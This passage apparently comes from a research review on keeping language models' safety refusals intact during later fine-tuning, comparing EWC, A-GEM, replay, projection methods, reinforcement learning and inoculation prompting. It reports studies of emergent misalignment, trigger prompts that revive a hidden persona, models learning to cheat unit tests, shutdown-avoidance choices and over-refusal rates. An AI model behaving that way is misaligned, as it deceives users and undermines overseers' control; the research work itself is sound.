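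Leaving out the pairs can make both estimates wrong. In the earlier two-weight example, the estimate for the cliff edge is u + v and the estimate for the path is u, with u = 0 and v = −10 after the fall. Both weights matter equally for the edge, so each has an importance of 1. If the correct estimate for the path is now 5 and λ is 1, training with EWC ends at u = 2.5 and v = −10. The path estimate rises only halfway to 5, and the edge estimate rises from −10 to −7.5. The full matrix would penalise only changes in the sum u + v, so training could reach u = 5 and v = −15, which makes both estimates correct.

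The penalty is also accurate only near the original weights. Suppose a single score determines whether a model refuses, and the model refuses 99% of the time. The Fisher information of that score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a model that refuses half the time. If training lowers the refusal rate from 99% to 50%, the true divergence is 0.64, but the quadratic approximation gives only 0.10. EWC may therefore give the least protection to the refusals a model has learned best.

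### Holding the network's internal numbers steady

Learning without forgetting leaves the weights free to move and restricts what the network computes. In the version that Alssum and colleagues tested, the loss is

L = L_new + β · |h(x) − h*(x)|²,

where *x* is an example from the new data, h(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer, and h*(x) is the same list in the original model. The developer needs a copy of the original model but no old examples.

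Output matching, the form of replay described earlier, makes a similar comparison on stored harmful requests. Learning without forgetting compares the two models only on the new data, which may include no harmful requests. When the new data is all mathematics or code, the method can protect refusals only if the changes that weaken them also alter the model's outputs on those tasks.

### Removing the conflicting part of an update

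A-GEM, described earlier, acts when the gradient for the new data conflicts with the gradient for a sample of stored safety examples. It then replaces the new gradient with

g = g_new − (g_new · g_safe / |g_safe|²) · g_safe.

For example, a network with two weights might have g_new = (1, −3) and g_safe = (1, 1). Their dot product is −2 and the squared length of g_safe is 2, so A-GEM adds (1, 1) to the new gradient and gets (2, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the original step would have lowered the new loss by about 1.0 and raised the safety loss by 0.2. The corrected step lowers the new loss by about 0.8, a fifth less, and leaves the safety loss unchanged.

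This holds only for small steps and for the stored examples in the sample. If the safety loss rises anyway, A-GEM does nothing to reduce it, whereas replay keeps training the model to reduce it. A-GEM also can't help at the start if the model fits its safety examples perfectly, because g_safe is then zero.

### A direct comparison with replay

Alssum and colleagues tested all these methods on the safety-trained Llama-2-7B described earlier. They fine-tuned copies of it on 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative, or 10,000 coding examples. They also tried model merging, which compares each weight's value after the safety training with its value after the new training, and keeps whichever is further from its value before either round of training. The table gives harmful compliance in per cent, with the score on the new task in brackets.

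| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0 (24.8) | 6.2 (95.4) | 46.4 (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8 (23.8) | 1.6 (92.2) | 8.7 (8.5) |
| Model merging | 16.0 (22.8) | 2.2 (90.4) | 9.3 (14.6) |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 (20.4) | 2.1 (94.5) | 4.3 (18.9) |
| A-GEM | 0.9 (22.6) | 1.6 (95.4) | 0.4 (20.7) |
| Output matching | 0.5 (22.0) | 0.7 (94.4) | 0.5 (18.9) |

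EWC's penalty was apparently too weak for mathematics, where the model learned the task but lost many of its refusals, and too strong for code, where the model lost more than half of its coding score. Coursey and colleagues' robot arm also lost most of its task performance under a similar penalty. The two best methods in the table, A-GEM and output matching, use stored safety examples throughout training. EWC uses old examples only once, to calculate how important each weight is.

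The mathematics test had only 500 problems, so a difference of two or three points between scores could be due to chance. Learning without forgetting may lower mathematics scores more in other models. Mistral-7B scored 49.8% after ordinary training and 48.2% with output matching, but only 36.6% with learning without forgetting.

The ranking changes when some of the new data is harmful. When 10% of the mathematics data was harmful, A-GEM did much worse than output matching, as described earlier, but learning without forgetting kept compliance at 2.7%. When the harmful share was 20%, compliance rose to 55.6% with learning without forgetting but was only 3.5% with output matching. At 30%, the figures were 59.9% and 4.8%. Alssum and colleagues attribute the sharp rise to a known weakness of distillation, which works poorly when the new data differ greatly from the original model's training data.

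In all three tasks, the compliance rates for learning without forgetting are the same to one decimal place whether or not a tenth of the training data is harmful. Separately trained models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one set of figures may have been copied by mistake. If so, the method might begin to fail at a lower share of harmful data than the results suggest.

Learning without forgetting resulted in less over-refusal than output matching. After training on the mathematics data with a tenth of it harmful, the model refused 3.0% of harmless but alarming requests, compared with 14.4% under output matching and 1.3% after ordinary training. Alssum and colleagues don't give these figures for EWC, A-GEM or the model before fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that output matching tends to preserve a model's existing over-refusal, so much of the 14.4% may have been there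 before fine-tuning.

### Protecting a few directions

Instead of comparing gradients at every step, a developer can find the directions in weight space that safety depends on and keep training out of them. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, built a system of this kind for models that learn several subjects in a row. It adds small sets of weights to the model, as LoRA does, and works as follows:

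1. The program calculates the Fisher matrix of each layer's added weights on 500 safety examples. It keeps the directions with the most effect on the answers, enough to cover 90% of the total. About eight directions per layer suffice, even in layers with 131,072 added weights.
2. During training, it removes the part of each gradient that lies along these directions. It relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety.
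3. It also penalises changes in the model's outputs on the safety examples.
4. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 other harmful requests. If refusals have fallen by more than 5%, it retrains the model for 200 steps on a mixture that includes the safety examples. It then recalculates the protected directions and merges them with the old ones.

Steps 3 and 4 are forms of replay, but the projection in step 2 seems to account for most of the safety gain. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code, with 5,000 examples of each. The projection alone raised the final safety score from about 44 to 82.4. The output penalty then added 1.3 points, and the retraining added 1.5.

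| Method | Safety score | Average score on the three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary training | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Safety examples mixed in (10%) | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Under ordinary training, the safety score fell to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after code. When Guo, Wu and Yiu added finance and general science, it fell to 24.9, compared with 81.6 for SafeAnchor. Results on Mistral-7B were similar after three subjects.

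The safety score averages the share of harmful requests refused, a truthfulness score and a measure of freedom from bias, so it is not a harmful compliance rate. Even a drop in refusals from 100% to zero would lower the average by only 33 points, so the 48-point fall means that truthfulness or bias got much worse too. Guo, Wu and Yiu use 91.4 both as the original model's average score and as its refusal rate when they calculate the threshold for retraining, although these are different quantities. They did not measure over-refusal.

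The comparison with mixed-in safety examples probably understates how well replay can work. Those examples came from BeaverTails, the public collection that had made Llama-3-8B much less safe in Fang and colleagues' experiment. SafeAnchor drew its 500 examples from the same collection but mainly used them to find directions. The study also did not test output matching from the original model, which had worked best for Alssum and colleagues.

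The results also conflict with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's finding that task order strongly affects how much safety a model loses. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained on medicine, law and code in all six orders, with five runs of each, and ordinary training always ended with a safety score between 40.5 and 44.9. That range is hardly larger than the variation between runs of the same order. Their safety score is an average, so changes in truthfulness or bias may offset changes in refusal. Their three subjects may also affect refusals in more similar ways than Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's code, German summaries and science questions do.

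### Whether safety has directions of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked in five models for directions that affect only safety and found none. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the mathematics update along those directions preserved more of the improvement than keeping an equally large random part, and doing this with the harmful update likewise preserved more of the harm. When they mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed these directions from the resulting update, usefulness and harmfulness fell together.

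These findings may be compatible with SafeAnchor's results. SafeAnchor works as long as a model can learn law or code without moving in the protected directions, even if those directions also matter for other things. Filtering harm out of mixed data is harder, because the harmful examples would have to move the weights in directions that useful learning doesn't need. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained only on harmless subjects. Alssum and colleagues tested a projection method, SafeLoRA, on data that was one-tenth harmful, and compliance ended between 24.4% and 72.4%.

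Springer and colleagues also object that the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move. A projection calculated only once would then protect directions that have become less important and leave newly sensitive ones unprotected. SafeAnchor's directions did rotate, but slowly. On a scale where 1 means no change, their similarity from one subject to the next was between 0.87 and 0.91, and over all three subjects it was 0.82. Without the updates in step 4, the final safety score was 80.1 instead of 85.2.

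### Learning from the model's own answers

A developer can also limit how far the weights move by changing how the model learns the new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that somebody else wrote, while in reinforcement learning it writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-weight model both ways on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. At equal skill on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of its other abilities.

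Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less than supervised fine-tuning does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, using one wording in 30% of its answers and another in 10%. Reinforcement learning can reach perfect accuracy by scaling both up proportionally, to 75% and 25%. If the examples for supervised fine-tuning all use the second wording, that wording has to go from 10% to 100%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new answers from the old is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.9, for reinforcement learning and ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, for supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the policy with the smallest such divergence among those that always answer correctly.

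Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the divergence between a model's old and new answers on the new task predicts how much it forgets old tasks. They measured the divergence of the old answers from the new, which predicted forgetting slightly better than the reverse. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. The Fisher-weighted change in the weights, which is essentially what EWC penalises, explained only 58% in the small network. When they chose training labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

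Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap but a weaker link with divergence. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow detailed instructions, its average accuracy on other tasks fell by 27.8 points with supervised fine-tuning and 3.4 with reinforcement learning. Across two smaller models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Models that trained on their own answers still forgot a lot if they had written those answers before training began, but much less if they wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data. In a simple simulation, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

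Later work tries to get the same benefit in other ways. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps supervised fine-tuning but makes its examples more like the model's own output. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as feedback on a failed attempt. This preserved earlier abilities slightly better than standard reinforcement learning did. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a similar method to teach safety, and reports that it reduces reasoning ability less than training on fixed examples does.

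There is less evidence about refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test them. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their five other tasks, but their published figures combine all five. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) measured safety directly in models trained on mathematics or code. On average, harmful compliance fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

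The average makes reinforcement learning look safer than it was. The improvement came from two models that started as a specialised mathematics model, which initially complied with 62.6% of the requests in the largest test. In the three models that started as ordinary chat models, compliance on that test rose by between 0.6 and 5.8 points. The largest rise, from 9.9% to 15.7%, was in a model with 32 billion weights. Two supervised versions of the same model reached 27.5% and 50.3%, so reinforcement learning still did less damage. But the supervised models had learned from different data, which could explain part of the gap.

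Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged if success at the task is unrelated to safety. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each possible response to a request by a factor that depends only on the response's reward. If neither refusing nor answering a harmful request is rewarded, the probabilities of refusing and answering stay the same. The proof treats each request separately, so it doesn't cover interference between requests in a real network, where training on mathematics also moves weights that produce refusals.

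The damage to safety also depends heavily on the reward. According to *Bait* (2026), several groups have found that reinforcement learning with a reward for harmful behaviour damages safety more than supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples, while leaving the model's abilities intact. An ordinary reward can also damage safety. In Shao and colleagues' study, the model that practised on coding problems it wrote itself became steadily less safe, even though it learned from its own answers throughout.

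## Training schedules and contexts suggested by extinction research

Replay, separate detectors and limits on weight changes all protect old learning while a model learns something new. A developer could also make the safe behaviour last longer from the start by choosing when and in what settings to teach it. Animal trainers make similar choices, and a neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years describes some of their methods in an online essay, with suggestions for language models. Theories of extinction suggest other methods. Researchers have tested several of these ideas on models, though seldom with animal research in mind.

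### Teaching in many settings

A dog that learns to sit on command during a class in the park may not do it at home, because it can't tell whether the word "sit" mattered, or the park, or the cookie in the trainer's hand. Trainers therefore vary the place, the person and the reward, and keep only the word the same.

In Bouton's theory, what an animal learns second depends more on context than what it learns first. A language model learns to refuse after it learns to answer, so if safety training covers only one kind of conversation, the earlier behaviour might return in others.

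*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. GPT-4o, trained to write insecure code without warning the user, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. After further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, it gave almost no malicious answers to ordinary questions. But when told to format its answers as a Python string, it gave malicious answers 0.41% of the time, while the original model gave none.

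This resembles an ABA renewal experiment, with coding as the first context and ordinary conversation as the second. The effect was small, but much larger when the insecure code and the harmless conversations were in the same dataset. When 20% of that dataset was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions were malicious, but the coding format raised this to 22.3%.

These results show that good behaviour can depend on context, but not that more varied training would make it less dependent. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came closer to testing this. They trained models on a large number of documents about a charter of seven rules for assigning ships to trade routes, then on worked examples that involved only five of the rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that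 was not trained on the documents. In a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Describing a rule helped, but much less than demonstrating it, so developers probably need to demonstrate safe behaviour in each kind of situation that matters.

Varied training may still do little to protect refusal against interference from later training. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematics with one template, its refusals also weakened under templates they had not used. Teaching refusal in many settings could make it less dependent on any one setting without making the weights that produce it harder to change.

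### Giving unwanted learning its own context

Developers can also use context to limit the effects of bad habits in otherwise useful training data. Training on those data only in a distinctive context might keep the model from repeating the habits in other contexts.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this by training GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, with the answers written in Spanish and all capitals, and adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered other questions in English but often still used capitals. Telling a model that it was malicious and evil while training it on insecure code greatly reduced the resulting emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used the method in training its production models.

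The comparison with animals is loose. Any recognisably different chamber can serve as a context for a rat, but Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the instruction's meaning mattered for models. They trained models on code that cheated by passing only the tests it was shown. Instructions to write such code reduced how much the models learned to cheat, while unrelated instructions, such as not to use C#, worked much worse.

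Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. Ordinary training on text raises the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. Then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so training does little to change the model's general preference for English. The capitals still have a low probability, so the model learns to produce them.

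In the latent-cause theory, a large surprise protects old learning by leading the animal to infer a new situation, whereas an inoculation prompt protects it by removing the surprise. This account of inoculation fits another of Wichers and colleagues' results: in most of their tests, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also inoculated better against it. It also suggests that models that are good at refusing may be harder to inoculate, since *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often fail to produce harmful behaviour, possibly because the model refuses.

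The confined behaviour can also return, much as in renewal. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten versions of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." They then asked each version its name in the same format as those answers. Without the inoculation prompt, seven of the ten versions called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the prompt restored, the nine versions in which inoculation had worked did so almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, so a prompt can bring the behaviour back by resembling the original, even if it means the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that revive most of the behaviour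 also produce internal activations closest to those under the inoculation prompt.

One remedy is to mark the context with something that users are unlikely to reproduce. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a quarantine token, but mentioning quarantine in a prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. The learned label in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) seems harder to trigger, because none of 1,040 typed prompts put one model into the internal state that the label produced. However, that method failed on two of its tasks.

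Another remedy follows the earlier advice to vary the context. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), researchers kept the inoculation prompt only for examples that showed the unwanted trait and gave the other examples neutral prompts. Across six experiments, this reduced the average leakage of the trait into ordinary use, and varied neutral prompts reduced it further than a single one.

### Teaching safety early

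An animal's first memory depends less on context than its second, so a developer might teach safety during pretraining, the model's first broad training on text. The neuroscientist also recommends starting early, because very young animals learn more easily and their early lessons may be harder to override.

Safety training during pretraining seems to last. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two models with 1.7 billion weights. One had ordinary pretraining, while the other's pretraining data included harmful web pages rewritten as cautious explanations, refusals and moral lessons. Both then had the same safety fine-tuning. After further training on mathematics, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in the first model but little in the second. However, the second model was considerably worse at general tasks.

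Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text that included about 1% invented documents about well-behaved AI systems. The models then had to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. Models trained with the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for models trained without them. After both groups received identical further training and an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 9% with the documents and 34% without.

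But safety text also seems to work when it is added late. Tice and colleagues got nearly the same result by adding about a tenth as many documents in the last 1% of this training. After the later training, those models chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety data was introduced. After fine-tuning on mathematics, models that first received safety data about 20% of the way through pretraining were the safest under ordinary text generation. Introducing it from the beginning was best only with a generation method that discards continuations the model itself flags as unsafe. However, the first 20% of pretraining contained only text rated safe, so the models that received safety data at 20% had not learned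 from harmful text first.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against putting safety first. The researchers trained a partly trained model with a billion weights on equal amounts of filtered web text and safety text, in one order or the other. Every version then learned to refuse from the same examples, and was trained further in the same way on AI feedback about which of two answers was better. The table shows how many percentage points each version's refusal rate fell during that last stage.

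| Source of harmful requests | Safety text first | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| XSTest | 50.7 | 34.8 |

The safety text didn't make the models refuse more at first, but when it came last, just before they learned to refuse, it made those refusals more durable. This benefit nearly disappeared when the text made up only about 0.01% of the training up to that point, so the small amounts that worked here might do little in a much larger model. The text also increased over-refusal.

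A model can also gain some of this durability after pretraining. Shang and colleagues had an ordinary model write its own responses to safety prompts while the safety-pretrained model corrected the ordinary model's probabilities token by token. Later training on mathematics raised the ordinary model's harmful compliance by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 after the usual safety fine-tuning alone. How a model learns safety may therefore matter as much as when it learns it.

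Developers could easily miss such differences. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, mixed music data into pretraining before a dedicated stage of music training. This made almost no difference to performance right after that stage, but the models kept more of what they had learned when later trained on chemistry. The study tested skills, not refusals, in models with at most a billion weights.

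The analogy fails mainly because an animal's first memory applies across contexts for a reason that may not hold for networks. In the theory described earlier, the animal ignores its surroundings while the cue reliably predicts the outcome. Gradient descent has no such rule, and later training can change weights that earlier learning depends on.

Baines and colleagues showed that a small amount of contrary training can do this. They gave GLM-4.5-Air text about the charter, then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this rate to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

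### Reinforcing occasionally

A trained dog can also lose a lesson after a few contrary experiences, such as a chance to steal a turkey. Trainers therefore keep reinforcing good behaviour from time to time. Intermittent rewards can also make a behaviour last longer after the rewards stop.

Animals rewarded for only some of their responses keep responding longer after rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. This is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Anselme and Güntürkün describe it as robust and report that it occurs even when both groups respond equally often before rewards stop. Such persistence would be useful in the wild, where leopards succeed in only 14–38% of their hunts and would starve if they gave up after a few failures.

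The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite, that learning fades faster after intermittent reward than after constant reward. If an animal gets a reward half the time, the cue's strength hovers around 0.5 instead of 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, that strength falls to 0.11 after about seven unrewarded trials, compared with ten for an animal that always got the reward.

The latent-cause theory better explains why extinction is slower after intermittent rewards. In the earlier example, a rat that expected a shock on 90% of trials thought a new situation more likely than the old one after two trials without a shock. If an animal starts from the same odds but is used to rewards on only 60% of trials, each missing reward multiplies the odds that the old situation still holds by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, so the animal needs 11 trials to reach the same conclusion. Anselme and Güntürkün discuss other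 explanations, including that the animal has learned to tolerate failure or pays less attention to the context during extinction.

Continuing to reinforce safe behaviour has good support in language models, where replaying a few hundred stored refusals often prevented most of the loss of this behaviour. The case for reinforcing it only intermittently is much weaker. A value network learns by much the same rule as Rescorla and Wagner's, so rewarding a safe action only half the time might give it a lower value and make it easier to lose. The animal evidence also comes mostly from animals searching for food, and missing rewards are not what weakens refusals during harmless fine-tuning. The replay experiments don't settle whether intermittent reinforcement helps, because every stored refusal in them was a full training example.

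### Slow, unmarked change

The reasoning behind partial reinforcement also implies a drawback. If an animal doesn't infer from missing rewards that it is in a new situation, it will eventually revise what it learned about the old one, as rats seemed to do when their shocks gradually became rarer.

By analogy, a long series of small changes to the training data might erase refusals that an abrupt change would only hide. A developer who slowly phased out safety examples might see nothing alarming at any stage and end up with refusals that were harder to restore. The evidence for this comes from experiments on rats, not on models.

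Dubiński and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained two models, each with an inoculation prompt, on answers that ranged from likely to very unlikely for that model. The less likely the answers were, the more misbehaviour later returned in response to cues from training. This could mean that models tie surprising lessons more closely to their context. But surprising examples also produce larger weight changes, so the models may instead have learned more of the bad behaviour.

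Luo and colleagues' experiment with the invented language suggests the opposite, since a lower learning rate protected the network's old representations more than its old outputs. But lowering the learning rate differs from changing the data gradually. Researchers could test the prediction directly by training two copies of a model on the same new examples, phased in gradually for one and introduced all at once for the other, and then comparing how easily their refusals return.

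### Learning after deployment

The neuroscientist's essay also proposes continuing safety training after a model's release. A puppy that has learned not to jump on people starts again if nobody at home enforces the rule. To prevent a similar lapse in the model, a developer could build in a monitor that users cannot alter, which would check the model's reasoning and answers and give occasional feedback. The essay acknowledges that the monitor would be inflexible, that people might get around it, and that the developer alone would control the model's values.

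For models that also learn from individual users, the essay suggests splitting each adjustable weight into three parts:

weight = fixed part + fast part + slow part.

The fixed part never changes after release. The fast part learns quickly from the user but soon decays to zero, as a dog might learn that it can steal food at today's barbecue. The slow part learns gradually from both the user and the monitor, and decays far more slowly.

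Even if the fast and slow parts decay, they could still outweigh the fixed part. Suppose the fixed part is −8 and a user's feedback raises the fast part by 1 a day and the slow part by 0.1. If the fast part loses half its value each day, it levels off at 2. If the slow part loses 1% a day, it rises towards 10 and outweighs the fixed part on its own after about 160 days. To prevent this, the design would need a cap on the slow part or enough opposing feedback from the monitor.

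Readers of the essay objected that deployed models mostly don't update their weights, and the neuroscientist agreed and revised the essay. The objection probably still holds for most models in late 2026. Feng and colleagues, for instance, say that a developer usually trains a model and hands it over to others, who then fine-tune it. The comparison with the puppy fails here because the puppy keeps learning at home, while a model with fixed weights can't lose its training through use alone.

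Some of the experimental agents that Shao and colleagues studied update their own weights as they practise tasks, so the proposal applies more directly to them. Others only save notes. Splitting the weights would not help those agents, because their refusals weakened without any change to the weights. But a developer could apply the same idea to the notes by deleting each one after a while unless a safety check confirmed it.
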